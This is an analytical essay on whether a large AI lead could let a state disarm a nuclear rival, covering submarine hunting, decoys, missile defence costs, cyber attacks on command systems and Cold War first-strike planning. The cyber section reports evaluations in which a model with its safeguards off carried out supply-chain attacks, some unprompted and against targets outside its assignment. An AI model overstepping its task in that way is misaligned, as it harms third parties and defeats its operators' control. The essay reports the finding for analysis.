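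Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for "the next 20 years and beyond". His case is strong for rivals with similar technology, but he assumes both sides' sensors will improve in parallel, and a large lead in AI would break that assumption. The weaker side would still have shorter supply lines, land-based aircraft and years of recordings from its own waters. Those advantages would slow a more advanced attacker, but nobody has shown that they would stop one decades ahead.

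### The argument for transparent oceans

Some analysts expect the search to become much easier well before then. Stupples, of City St George's, University of London, thinks the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. He argues that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vessels are changing submarine hunting, which has mostly depended on listening. In the Asia Times version of his essay, he compares the change to the development of meteorology from observation into forecasting. An AI system would learn how submarines behave and predict where they were going, without having to wait for the next detection.

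Forecasting is the strongest part of this argument because it could shrink the search areas in the first table. A submarine is likelier to be in some parts of the 155,000 square km circle than others, because it has orders, a return date and a captain with habits, and it must avoid shallow water and busy shipping lanes. If AI could rule out nine-tenths of the circle, a day-old sighting would be about as useful as one less than eight hours old is now. However, a navy can make its patrols less predictable by choosing part of each route at random. AI can't predict those choices from past data, although the submarine's need to return to port limits them.

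Another Asia Times article reports that Stupples also drew a comparison with radar, which made aircraft easier to find in the last century. This comparison is weaker because radar passes through air but not seawater. The same article describes Chinese claims that a sensor network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that such a network would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines.

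Other supporters of the argument emphasize new equipment. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, warned that detection methods that do not depend on a submarine's noise could make crewed submarines much riskier to operate. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes AI eventually coordinating swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow missile submarines. Unlike a single searcher, a swarm can watch many places at once. But swarms still need energy, repairs and communications far from home, and Stefanick's drone calculation shows how quickly the number of drones needed grows.

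A state could also make a strait or the approaches to a port very hard for submarines to cross undetected, while submarines in the open ocean remained almost as hard to find as before. This would hurt China and Russia more than the United States if their submarines had to leave their bastions, and less if the submarines could stay inside. Most of the technology discussed here works best in small areas near friendly bases, which is mainly where a defender wants to use it.

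### Mobile launchers

A mobile missile launcher in the open is much easier to see than a submarine, but Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that launchers can be hidden under nets and bridges or in tunnels. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that advanced technology is making the United States and other countries increasingly able to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile".

The difficulty of finding mobile missiles depends first on the alert level. The surprise attack that Pimpale favours would hit the launchers in their garrisons, so it would need no tracking. He thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still find most of the launchers once they have dispersed. A defender could reduce the danger of surprise by always keeping some launchers on the move, but that costs money, wears out vehicles and crews, and puts nuclear weapons on the roads if the warheads go too.

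Ordinary satellite cameras do not work at night or through cloud, and this leaves crucial gaps in the tracking of mobile missiles, according to an initial analysis in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021). Radar satellites are the most promising way to fill these gaps. Because a launcher moves more than four times as fast as the submarine in the first table, a sighting of it becomes outdated about 19 times as quickly. So a useful radar network would have to pass over every few minutes rather than every few hours.

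Even with frequent coverage, a searcher must recognise the same vehicle on each pass. Suppose a satellite passes every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and correctly matches a launcher to its earlier track 99 per cent of the time. The chance of following that launcher for a day without a mistake is 38 per cent. With 99.9 per cent accuracy it rises to 91 per cent, but the chance of following all 132 of China's launchers for a day without a mistake is only about 1 in 320,000. These figures understate how many launchers a searcher could locate at a given moment, because it can find lost ones again, but they show why photographing every launcher at some point during the week is of little use.

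Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* examines whether a proposed American network called Space Radar could track China's DF-31, a road-mobile missile. Li doubted that it could do so persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures. But he did not conclude that the missiles were safe, because the United States had a large arsenal, and an attacker with many warheads can make up for some uncertainty by using more of them. He concluded that neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

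An attacker that can strike a mobile launcher quickly may need fewer weapons to destroy it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, gives the example of a launcher hiding in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A single conventional weapon already waiting nearby might be enough, because it could strike before the launcher moved. Halving the delay between sighting and attack cuts the area the launcher could have reached by three-quarters. AI might help an attacker more on land than at sea, since the slow step on land is often interpreting images, which computers can already do quickly.

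However, the attacker would need to have those waiting weapons deep inside Russia or China before the war started, while air defence crews were looking for them. This would be much more practical against a small country with weak air defences, but even there the record is discouraging, as the American search for Iraqi launchers in 1991 showed.

### Decoys and deception

Decoys can help submarines and mobile missiles escape a searcher even when sensors can detect them. At sea, the simplest decoy is an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine. It is more convincing in shallow water, which strips out the high frequencies that might give the recording away. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 km. Stefanick cautions that outsiders cannot confirm whether it works.

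A few decoys make little difference to a long search. Decoys lengthen a search in proportion to how often the searcher meets one and how long each takes to dismiss. If an attack submarine meets a decoy after every 20 hours of searching and spends 10 hours on each, the search takes about 50 percent longer, so Stefanick's 180 days become 270. If it meets one after every 5 hours, the search takes three times as long. Each investigation also gives the defender another chance to detect the attack submarine.

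On land, the attacker's image analysis would also have to tell real launchers from decoys. Suppose China surrounded each of its 132 mobile launchers with four decoys, for a total of 660 possible targets. An AI system that correctly dismissed 90 per cent of the decoys would leave only about 53 of them. But if it also had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each real launcher for a decoy, the chance that it kept all 132 launchers on the target list would be 27 per cent. An attacker that did not trust the system would have to treat all 660 targets as real, which might be possible with enough cheap, accurate weapons.

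Edward Geist argues that AI may help hiders more than searchers. In 2019, he and fellow RAND researcher Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception could turn out to be AI's "killer app" in war. Generative AI can already produce convincing pictures, voices and signals, and the hider can also target any AI the searcher uses to interpret its data. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a very capable AI system might insert fake images into a satellite feed, send misleading data to automatic detection systems, or direct drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine.

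The hider also has better information. It knows where its own submarines and launchers are, so it can check which disguises work against its own sensors. The searcher rarely learns whether a faint contact was a submarine, a decoy or a whale, so it has few confirmed examples for training its AI. In bastions, the hider can also record the background noise continuously for years.

Deception is still hard for a state that is far behind. A decoy must fool all of a searcher's sensors at once, and a loudspeaker lacks a submarine's wake and magnetic field. A more advanced searcher might also recognise fakes that passed the hider's own tests. The argument that AI favours hiding is therefore strongest when both sides have good AI. For a much weaker side, crude measures such as tunnels are probably more dependable than clever ones, because image analysis cannot show where in a tunnel a launcher is.

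Successful deception might not make the world feel safer. The Modern War Institute essay quotes Geist's warning that a world where deception dominates "appears incompatible with strategic stability" as Western strategists usually understand it. If neither side could count the other's weapons, each might build more and spy more aggressively. But a leader who could not tell real launchers from decoys would have good reason not to attack. This second effect bears more directly on a first strike, because the attacker needs to be certain which launchers are real.

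### What would show that the finder was winning

A navy can test new sensors against its own submarines, so the United States would probably know of its own breakthrough long before anyone else did. The most convincing evidence of one would be a series of trials in which searchers found several quiet submarines at once and tracked them for weeks while the crews did all they could to evade them. A single detection in good conditions would prove little, as would a high detection rate reported without the number of false alarms.

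Outsiders are unlikely to see such results. They might also miss an improvement in data analysis, which Winter-Levy concedes a rival could overlook. The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* suggests that advanced sensors are unlikely to upset stability until the other side realises its vessels are being tracked. That eases the worry about panic, but it also means a deterrent could weaken for years without any public sign.

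The behaviour of governments that rely on these weapons would be better evidence than their statements. The United States now sends its missile submarines to sea largely without escorts because its navy is confident that nobody can find them. If it began to surround them with protective forces or keep them close to home, as Russia and China do, that would suggest it had lost some of this confidence. A government that rushed to build tunnels for its mobile launchers, or kept more of them dispersed in peacetime, would suggest a similar loss of confidence in hiding them.

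## Whether defences or attacks on command could stop retaliation

An attacker that misses a submarine or a few mobile launchers can still try to shoot down the missiles they fire, or to keep the launch order from reaching them. Missile defence has a long public record of tests and budgets, but almost everything about attacks on command systems is secret, so conclusions about those attacks have to be more tentative.

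### How decoys defeat interception in space

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the example of an intercontinental missile that flies from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright exhaust that satellites can detect. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and lasts less than a minute.

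The United States built its main defence for the midcourse phase, which gives interceptors the most time. Decoys also work best in this phase, because with no air to slow it, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The defender has to shoot at every object that might be a warhead, and may run out of interceptors.

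AI might tell warheads from decoys better than present software, but only if the sensors record some difference between them. An interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the target, first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. The atmosphere separates them because air slows a balloon decoy much more than a warhead. A state with very cheap interceptors could therefore surround its cities with batteries and wait for the warheads to re-enter the atmosphere, but each battery would protect only a small area and have less than a minute to intercept them.

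The present American system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. In 20 tests since 1999, they destroyed their targets 11 times. The test conditions were favourable. In every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and no test has involved several attacking missiles at once. Commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so 44 are enough for about ten objects, including decoys. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and failed independently, at least one of four would hit about 96 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a single design flaw could make all four miss.

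Israel's defences, which Aschenbrenner uses as evidence, are a poor guide to how well a country could stop intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American systems stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range ballistic missiles in one Iranian attack. Those missiles flew at about 3 km a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7 km a second.

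The Society concludes that American defences are weak even against North Korean missiles and will probably remain so for 15 years. It did not study Russian or Chinese missiles, which are more numerous and more sophisticated. It also did not consider a large lead in AI, which might shorten the decade or more that it allows for building a new system.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

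Destroying a missile in its boost phase avoids the problem of decoys, because the missile has not yet released them. But the interceptor must already be close by. Ships and aircraft cannot get close enough to launch sites deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends only a few minutes of that time near any one launch site.

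The number of interceptors this requires depends mainly on how long the missile burns. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for nearly five minutes. Once the launch is detected and a course calculated, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach it. The newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for less than three minutes, which leaves about 120 seconds. Because the interceptor also needs time to accelerate, this halves the distance it can cover and so quarters the area it protects. The Society therefore estimates that keeping one interceptor within reach of a single missile takes at least 400 in orbit for the Hwasong-15 and 1,600 for the Hwasong-18.

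Those figures assume no time is spent deciding whether to fire. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed against one Hwasong-18 from 1,600 to 3,600, and against ten launched together from 16,000 to 36,000. Launching missiles together helps the attacker because fresh interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into place.

Pimpale's assumption of 10,000 orbiting interceptors for each missile is therefore more cautious than it needs to be. Under that assumption, his constellation of 100,000 could stop only 10 missiles at once, while a Chinese missile submarine carries 12 and a Russian one 16. On the Society's figures, the constellation could engage between 27 and 62 solid-fuelled missiles at once. It might then stop the missiles from one to three Russian submarines that the first strike had missed, provided that every interceptor worked and the rival used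 no countermeasures.

### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to develop such interceptors on a smaller scale. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the country from attacks by both great and smaller powers. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Of this, $743 billion is for 7,800 interceptor satellites, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites could engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. Even with its ground-based layers, the system would be "overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a peer, according to Federal News Network's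 *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports Guetlein's reply that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". His first stage is much more modest than the system the CBO estimated. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* says it would use mostly existing equipment against a limited attack by a small state or a strike aimed at killing American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

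Golden Dome may not include space-based interceptors. Guetlein told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce them if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototypes. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said at the end of November that officials had dropped several companies from parts of the competition after the first milestone. SpaceX lost its place in the software work but can still compete to build the hardware. Firefly Aerospace, one of the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale used to estimate what AI could save, lost its place in the work on firing an interceptor from a spacecraft.

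Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. The administration asked for $17.5 billion for 2027, nearly all of it through a special budget procedure that needs only one party's votes. Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, published by the Cato Institute, which opposes the programme. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee thinks relying on the special procedure threatens the programme's success. Work continues with money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

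### Could AI make 100,000 interceptors affordable?

The CBO's figures allow a rough test of Pimpale's claim. The CBO assumes that each interceptor satellite costs $22 million. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years before air resistance brings them down, so a constellation of 100,000 would need about 20,000 replacements a year. The table compares the CBO's price with Pimpale's figure and with the Society's figure for the price per tonne of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites. The Starlink row assumes a 600 kg satellite, which is the Society's estimate for an interceptor and its housing.

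| Basis of the price | Each satellite | 100,000 satellites | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | $22 million | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| Starlink's price per tonne | $1.8 million | $180 billion | $36 billion |
| Pimpale | $0.2 million | $20 billion | $4 billion |

At the CBO's price the constellation is unaffordable, since replacements alone would take about two-fifths of an American defence budget of $1.1 trillion. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an even higher estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, which put the cost of up to 85,400 interceptors at as much as $6 trillion.

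Cheaper rockets would do little to lower the cost of such a defence. Payload, a space news outlet, reports that the CBO already assumes launch at $500 a kilogram. At that rate, launching a 600 kg satellite costs about $300,000. Albon (2025) reported the same conclusion a year earlier in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*. To lower the cost substantially, AI would have to make the interceptors cheaper to build.

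Pimpale's price is 110 times lower than the CBO's, although he forecasts only a tenfold fall in costs. A tenfold fall would still be enough, because it would bring the price close to what SpaceX already achieves with Starlink, and a superpower could afford the resulting $180 billion over several years. The Society cautions that no Pentagon programme has yet achieved commercial savings across a whole system, and that cheap commercial satellites tend to fail more often. An interceptor also needs powerful engines and precise sensors that a communications satellite lacks. Even so, AI could plausibly make 100,000 interceptors affordable, and a lead in AI seems more likely to remove the obstacle of cost than any other.

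AI cannot change the interceptors' orbits or the few minutes that a missile's engines burn. It could save the 30 seconds that people might take to decide, which would more than halve the number of interceptors needed. But software would then have about 45 seconds to distinguish a nuclear missile from, for example, a rocket carrying a satellite, without human help. A rival can also make interception harder by building missiles whose engines burn out sooner.

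The rival could also use anti-satellite weapons to open a gap in the constellation just before a launch. The Society thinks a rival might destroy or sabotage the first interceptors to reach orbit so that the leader never completes the system. A leader with enough money could replace its losses, but it would be fighting in space years before it was ready for a first strike.

Lasers would avoid the need for so many interceptors, because one laser can fire repeatedly. However, disabling a solid-fuelled missile from 300 km would take a 3-megawatt laser focused on it for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's deployed 60-kilowatt laser has one-fiftieth of that power. A large lead in research might close the gap, and a surprising advance is probably more likely in lasers than in interceptors.

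### Why defence matters more after a first strike

A missile defence that could not stop a whole arsenal might still stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Using the Society's figure of 1,600 interceptors per missile, Wilkins calculates that stopping about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles would take 1.2 million interceptors. This is a worst case, because it assumes that all the missiles are launched from one area within a few minutes. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 38 would remain. By the same arithmetic, stopping those would take 61,000 interceptors, and Pimpale's constellation would be large enough to provide them.

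A first strike also lowers the cost-exchange ratio. The Society puts the cost of one more intercontinental missile at about $20 million. The 1,600 more interceptors needed to counter it would cost $2.9 billion at the Starlink price, or 144 times as much. But if the strike destroys 19 of every 20 missiles on the ground, the rival has to spend $400 million on 20 missiles to get one more into the air, and the ratio falls to about seven to one. At Pimpale's price, the defence would be slightly cheaper than the missiles. The rival would do better to spend its money on making its missiles harder to find.

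A missile defence works best against a weakened retaliation, so a rival may see a large defence as preparation for an attack, whatever its owner intends. The Society lists support for a preventive war or a pre-emptive attack among the purposes people may see in a limited defence. The interceptors in such a defence could also destroy satellites, even those in very high orbits, where many early-warning satellites are. A rival would have to worry about losing its early warning just before a first strike.

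A defence against retaliation could be dangerous for several years before it worked well. It would protect the leader's cities only once it was nearly perfect, but the rival would feel threatened and have to start responding as soon as construction began.

### Weapons that avoid missile defences

Russia has responded by developing weapons that American interceptors are not designed to stop. They include a nuclear-powered cruise missile, gliders that manoeuvre on their way to the target, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russian television revealed as Status-6. In 2021, China tested a glider that travelled part of the way in orbit.

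A drone that takes days to cross an ocean is poorly suited to a surprise attack, but it could still be used to retaliate. A defence in space would not stop it, however many interceptors AI can make affordable. The leader would need a second defence along its coasts and a third against low-flying cruise missiles. If each defence had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping every weapon sent against it, there would be an 86 per cent chance that all three succeeded.

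These weapons still have to survive the first strike. Russia has very few submarines that can carry Poseidon, so an attacker could concentrate on finding them or destroy them in port. A trailing state would gain more from basing several modest delivery systems in different places than from building one exotic weapon.

### Silencing the order to fire

An attack that completely disabled a country's nuclear command and control would prevent it from retaliating, so the attacker would not need missile defence. Nuclear powers have therefore spent decades preparing to withstand such an attack. They have buried command posts under mountains and equipped aircraft to take over if the posts are destroyed. From 1961 to 1990 the United States kept one of these aircraft in the air at all times. Orders can travel by satellite, cable and several kinds of radio, including very low frequencies that reach submerged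 submarines.

States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let American commanders use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a further order.

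The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, but an attacker could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leaders.

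Backup routes for launch orders quickly reduce an attacker's chance of stopping retaliation. If an order can travel by five independent routes and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent. To have a 94 per cent chance of blocking all five, it would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent on each route. The attacker's chances would improve if the routes shared a weakness, such as the same software for checking that an order is genuine.

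Delaying a launch order is much easier than blocking it permanently, and a delay may be enough against missiles in silos. Pimpale argues that missiles fired from nearby submarines could arrive in less than 10 minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 to assess a warning and order a launch. Even a little interference could lengthen that process. But the defender's own submarines can wait weeks before firing, and a British captain who permanently loses contact with London still has the prime minister's letter of instructions. An attack on command can therefore help to defeat launch on warning, but it is a poor substitute for finding the defender's submarines.

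Killing the leaders could also remove the only people able to stop the war. Officers who inherited the authority to launch might have nobody to negotiate with and no way to learn what the attacker wanted. The first stage of Golden Dome could be somewhat stabilising, since protecting American leaders makes American retaliation more certain. It would threaten Russian or Chinese retaliation much less than a shield over American cities would.

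### AI and cyber attack

Cyber attack may still be the most likely way for a lead in AI to matter. Finding submarines and intercepting missiles require huge amounts of new equipment, which takes years to build, and a rival can watch the construction. A cyber attack requires mostly software, and writing software is what AI already does best. The leader could turn a breakthrough into a usable weapon in months, without any visible construction.

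Public tests show that AI models' cyber skills are improving quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, includes an estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every four months. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. In September 2026 the institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a trusted product or supplier, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

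That method matters because an isolated network still needs equipment, updates and repairs from outside. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no connection to the internet. But the plant used commercial controllers that anyone could buy and study. A nuclear command network may contain old or specially built equipment that an outsider has never seen, and some of its backups have no software to attack.

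An AI system can also fail any number of times on a test range. Suppose, generously, that each attempt on a real command network had the same 29 per cent chance of success. Ten independent attempts would then succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. If one failure in ten alerted the defender, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in at all would drop to about 80 per cent. The chance of getting into all of five separate networks would be about one in three, and the malware would then have to work everywhere at once.

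So the evaluations are good evidence that AI will soon make cyber attacks cheaper and more frequent, but weak evidence that it could stop a great power's nuclear forces from retaliating. A much more capable system might overcome some of the difficulty by reconstructing a secret network from fragments of intelligence, although the attacker could not be sure the reconstruction was right.

The more immediate danger is that a rival finds the malware. Software that only steals information can look the same as software meant to block a launch order, and a government that found it during a crisis might assume it was there to block a launch. The intrusion might even be unintended. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out the supply-chain attack without being asked, against targets outside its assignment. A leading state that used such systems for ordinary espionage could therefore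 break into a nuclear command network without having decided to.

### Automated retaliation

A state that feared an attack on its command system could let commanders launch without further orders, or build a system that launches by itself. Either step makes killing its leaders or cutting its communications much less useful to an attacker. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow their deaths also have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This may have been part of the appeal of the Soviet Perimeter system.

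Automatic retaliation increases the risk of launching by mistake. If a system had one chance in 1,000 of an accidental launch each year, the chance of an accident over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. At one in 100, it would be nearly 40 per cent. If an accident would be as bad as the attack the system is meant to prevent, automation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of an accident. A state that already has secure submarines can hardly gain that much, but one that expects to lose its submarines might. Turning the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned, reduces the time at risk, but false warnings may be most likely to cause a launch then.

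Automation might also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. They described a future Russian invasion of Estonia and randomly varied the threat that Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Participants read either a vague threat or an explicit nuclear threat that people or an automated system would carry out.

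Explicit threats, whether automated or not, were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. All three samples provided some evidence that automation added to this effect, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The public, but not members of Parliament, thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support higher military spending.

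The experiment concerned a threat made to support an invasion, where people have good reason to doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so automation would probably add less to its credibility. But automation could ensure retaliation even if the attacker had killed everyone entitled to order it. The attacker must know about the system for this to be a deterrent. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely secret, so an American president planning to destroy the Soviet leadership might not have known that the missiles could still be launched.

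## What past technology leads delivered

No state has ever launched a strike to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would work. But history does show how leaders behaved when they were far ahead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and for more than a decade afterwards it had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, it has also tried to destroy their missiles before they could fire them.

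### The nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it had few of them. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the military stored the early bombs in pieces, 39 men needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them.

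The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so a preventive attack would have had to defeat the country or stop it from building a bomb. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to study an atomic offensive from the air. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that even atomic strikes on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into western Europe, where it greatly outnumbered Western forces.

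Some Americans wanted to attack anyway. The idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, according to the military historian Gentile, but its supporters in government were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. They grew bolder after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his speech.

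The best-known study of this debate is Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article from the late 1980s. The title refers to the fear that American superiority would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg shows that preventive war had serious supporters in the American government, and that President Eisenhower was still raising the question in 1953. He finds that American leaders felt weak in 1950 and 1951, even though they had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. They expected a general war to begin with the loss of much of western Europe, so they tried not to widen the Korean War while they rearmed.

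The American nuclear stockpile passed 1,000 warheads only in 1953, four years after the United States lost its monopoly. A state can therefore invent a decisive weapon and lose its monopoly before it has built enough to win a war. The leading state Pimpale describes would run the same risk during the two to five years he allows for building its new weapons.

The leading country may also be slow to notice that its lead is over. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test within weeks, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials would not believe the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence.

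The monopoly is weak evidence that a state with a decisive weapon would hold back. American leaders disliked the idea of attacking first, but they also had no quick way to win, so it is unclear how much the dislike alone would have restrained them.

### The 1961 first-strike study

By 1961 the United States had a far larger usable nuclear force than the Soviet Union. The American Prospect (1994) describes an intelligence estimate from late that year that found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all at a test site and on low alert. The United States could deliver more than 3,400 nuclear bombs.

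In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to accept a new status for West Berlin. Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* how White House officials came to consider a first strike. If Western troops were losing a fight over Berlin and President Kennedy turned to nuclear weapons, his only plan was a massive attack on the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China, even if China had stayed out of the fighting. The Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

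An official panel expected the United States to prevail in a global nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) records that Kennedy said "And we call ourselves the human race" after a July briefing on the consequences of such a war.

Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, doubted that a president would order such an attack after losing a ground battle in Germany. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he sketched a much smaller surprise attack on the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States.

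| | Existing war plan, full force | Kaysen's raid |
|---|---|---|
| Points to hit | 1,077 | 88 |
| Aircraft and missiles | about 2,300 | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet deaths | 54% of the population | probably not much more than 500,000 |
| American casualties | at least 16 million | from none to many millions, depending on what survived |

Kaysen thought the raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but he gave no percentage and said it needed detailed study. Under the existing war plan, planners expected at least one weapon to go off at an average of 87 per cent of their aiming points. At that rate, Kaysen's raid would have missed about 11 of its 88 points, and the chance of hitting all of them would have been about 1 in 200,000. This rough comparison is somewhat harsh, because later waves could have returned to targets the first one missed, and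 some of the bases might have been empty.

The target list was uncertain too. Kaysen allowed for at most eight Soviet missile sites and thought only four of them could be targeted at the time. Soviet bombers might have moved to other bases or already been in the air, and missile submarines might have been at sea.

Kaysen's most important estimate was that between 5 million and 13 million Americans would die if the Soviets retaliated with only a few megatons against American cities, because so many people lived in New York and Chicago. He put the capacity of the whole Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, so a strike that eliminated 99 per cent of it could still have left enough to kill millions of Americans.

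Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible and how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. His advisers reported that the Soviets would need 5 to 10 minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled, but up to three hours on routine standby. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and would have led the attack, recommended striking first if nuclear war was inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. But he doubted the intelligence estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads.

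The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the existing plan and in effect rejected Kaysen's, which left Kennedy without a limited option. Kennedy wrote privately to Khrushchev to seek a settlement. He also approved a speech on 21 October in which a senior defence official described American nuclear strength and implied that the US government knew how few missiles the Soviets had.

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press count Berlin among the crises in which superiority helped the United States bargain, and in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) they call the benefits of the early American lead immense. Khrushchev dropped his deadline four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have been the reason. American superiority may still have influenced him, because he already knew how weak his missile force was.

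The lead may also have helped cause the next crisis. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy's officials boasted of their advantage and hinted they might use nuclear weapons first. Stung, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. This fits the view that a lead makes the weaker side take risks, although Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

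During the Cuban missile crisis, the general in charge of the proposed air strikes told Kennedy that he could not guarantee destroying all the missiles, even with hundreds of sorties planned for the first day, according to Robert McNamara's notes of the meeting (CWIHP Bulletin, 2024). Cuba should have been a far easier target than the Soviet Union, since it is a small island close to Florida and American aircraft had photographed the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of the strikes. Preble and Ruiz conclude from this crisis and three later ones that leaders found nuclear superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

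Whatever chance the United States had of limiting its losses soon disappeared. The panel that briefed Kennedy in 1961 still judged American forces superior in 1962. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* reports that in 1963 the panel found that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could escape very severe damage in a full nuclear war, even if the United States attacked first. Kennedy called the result a "nuclear stalemate".

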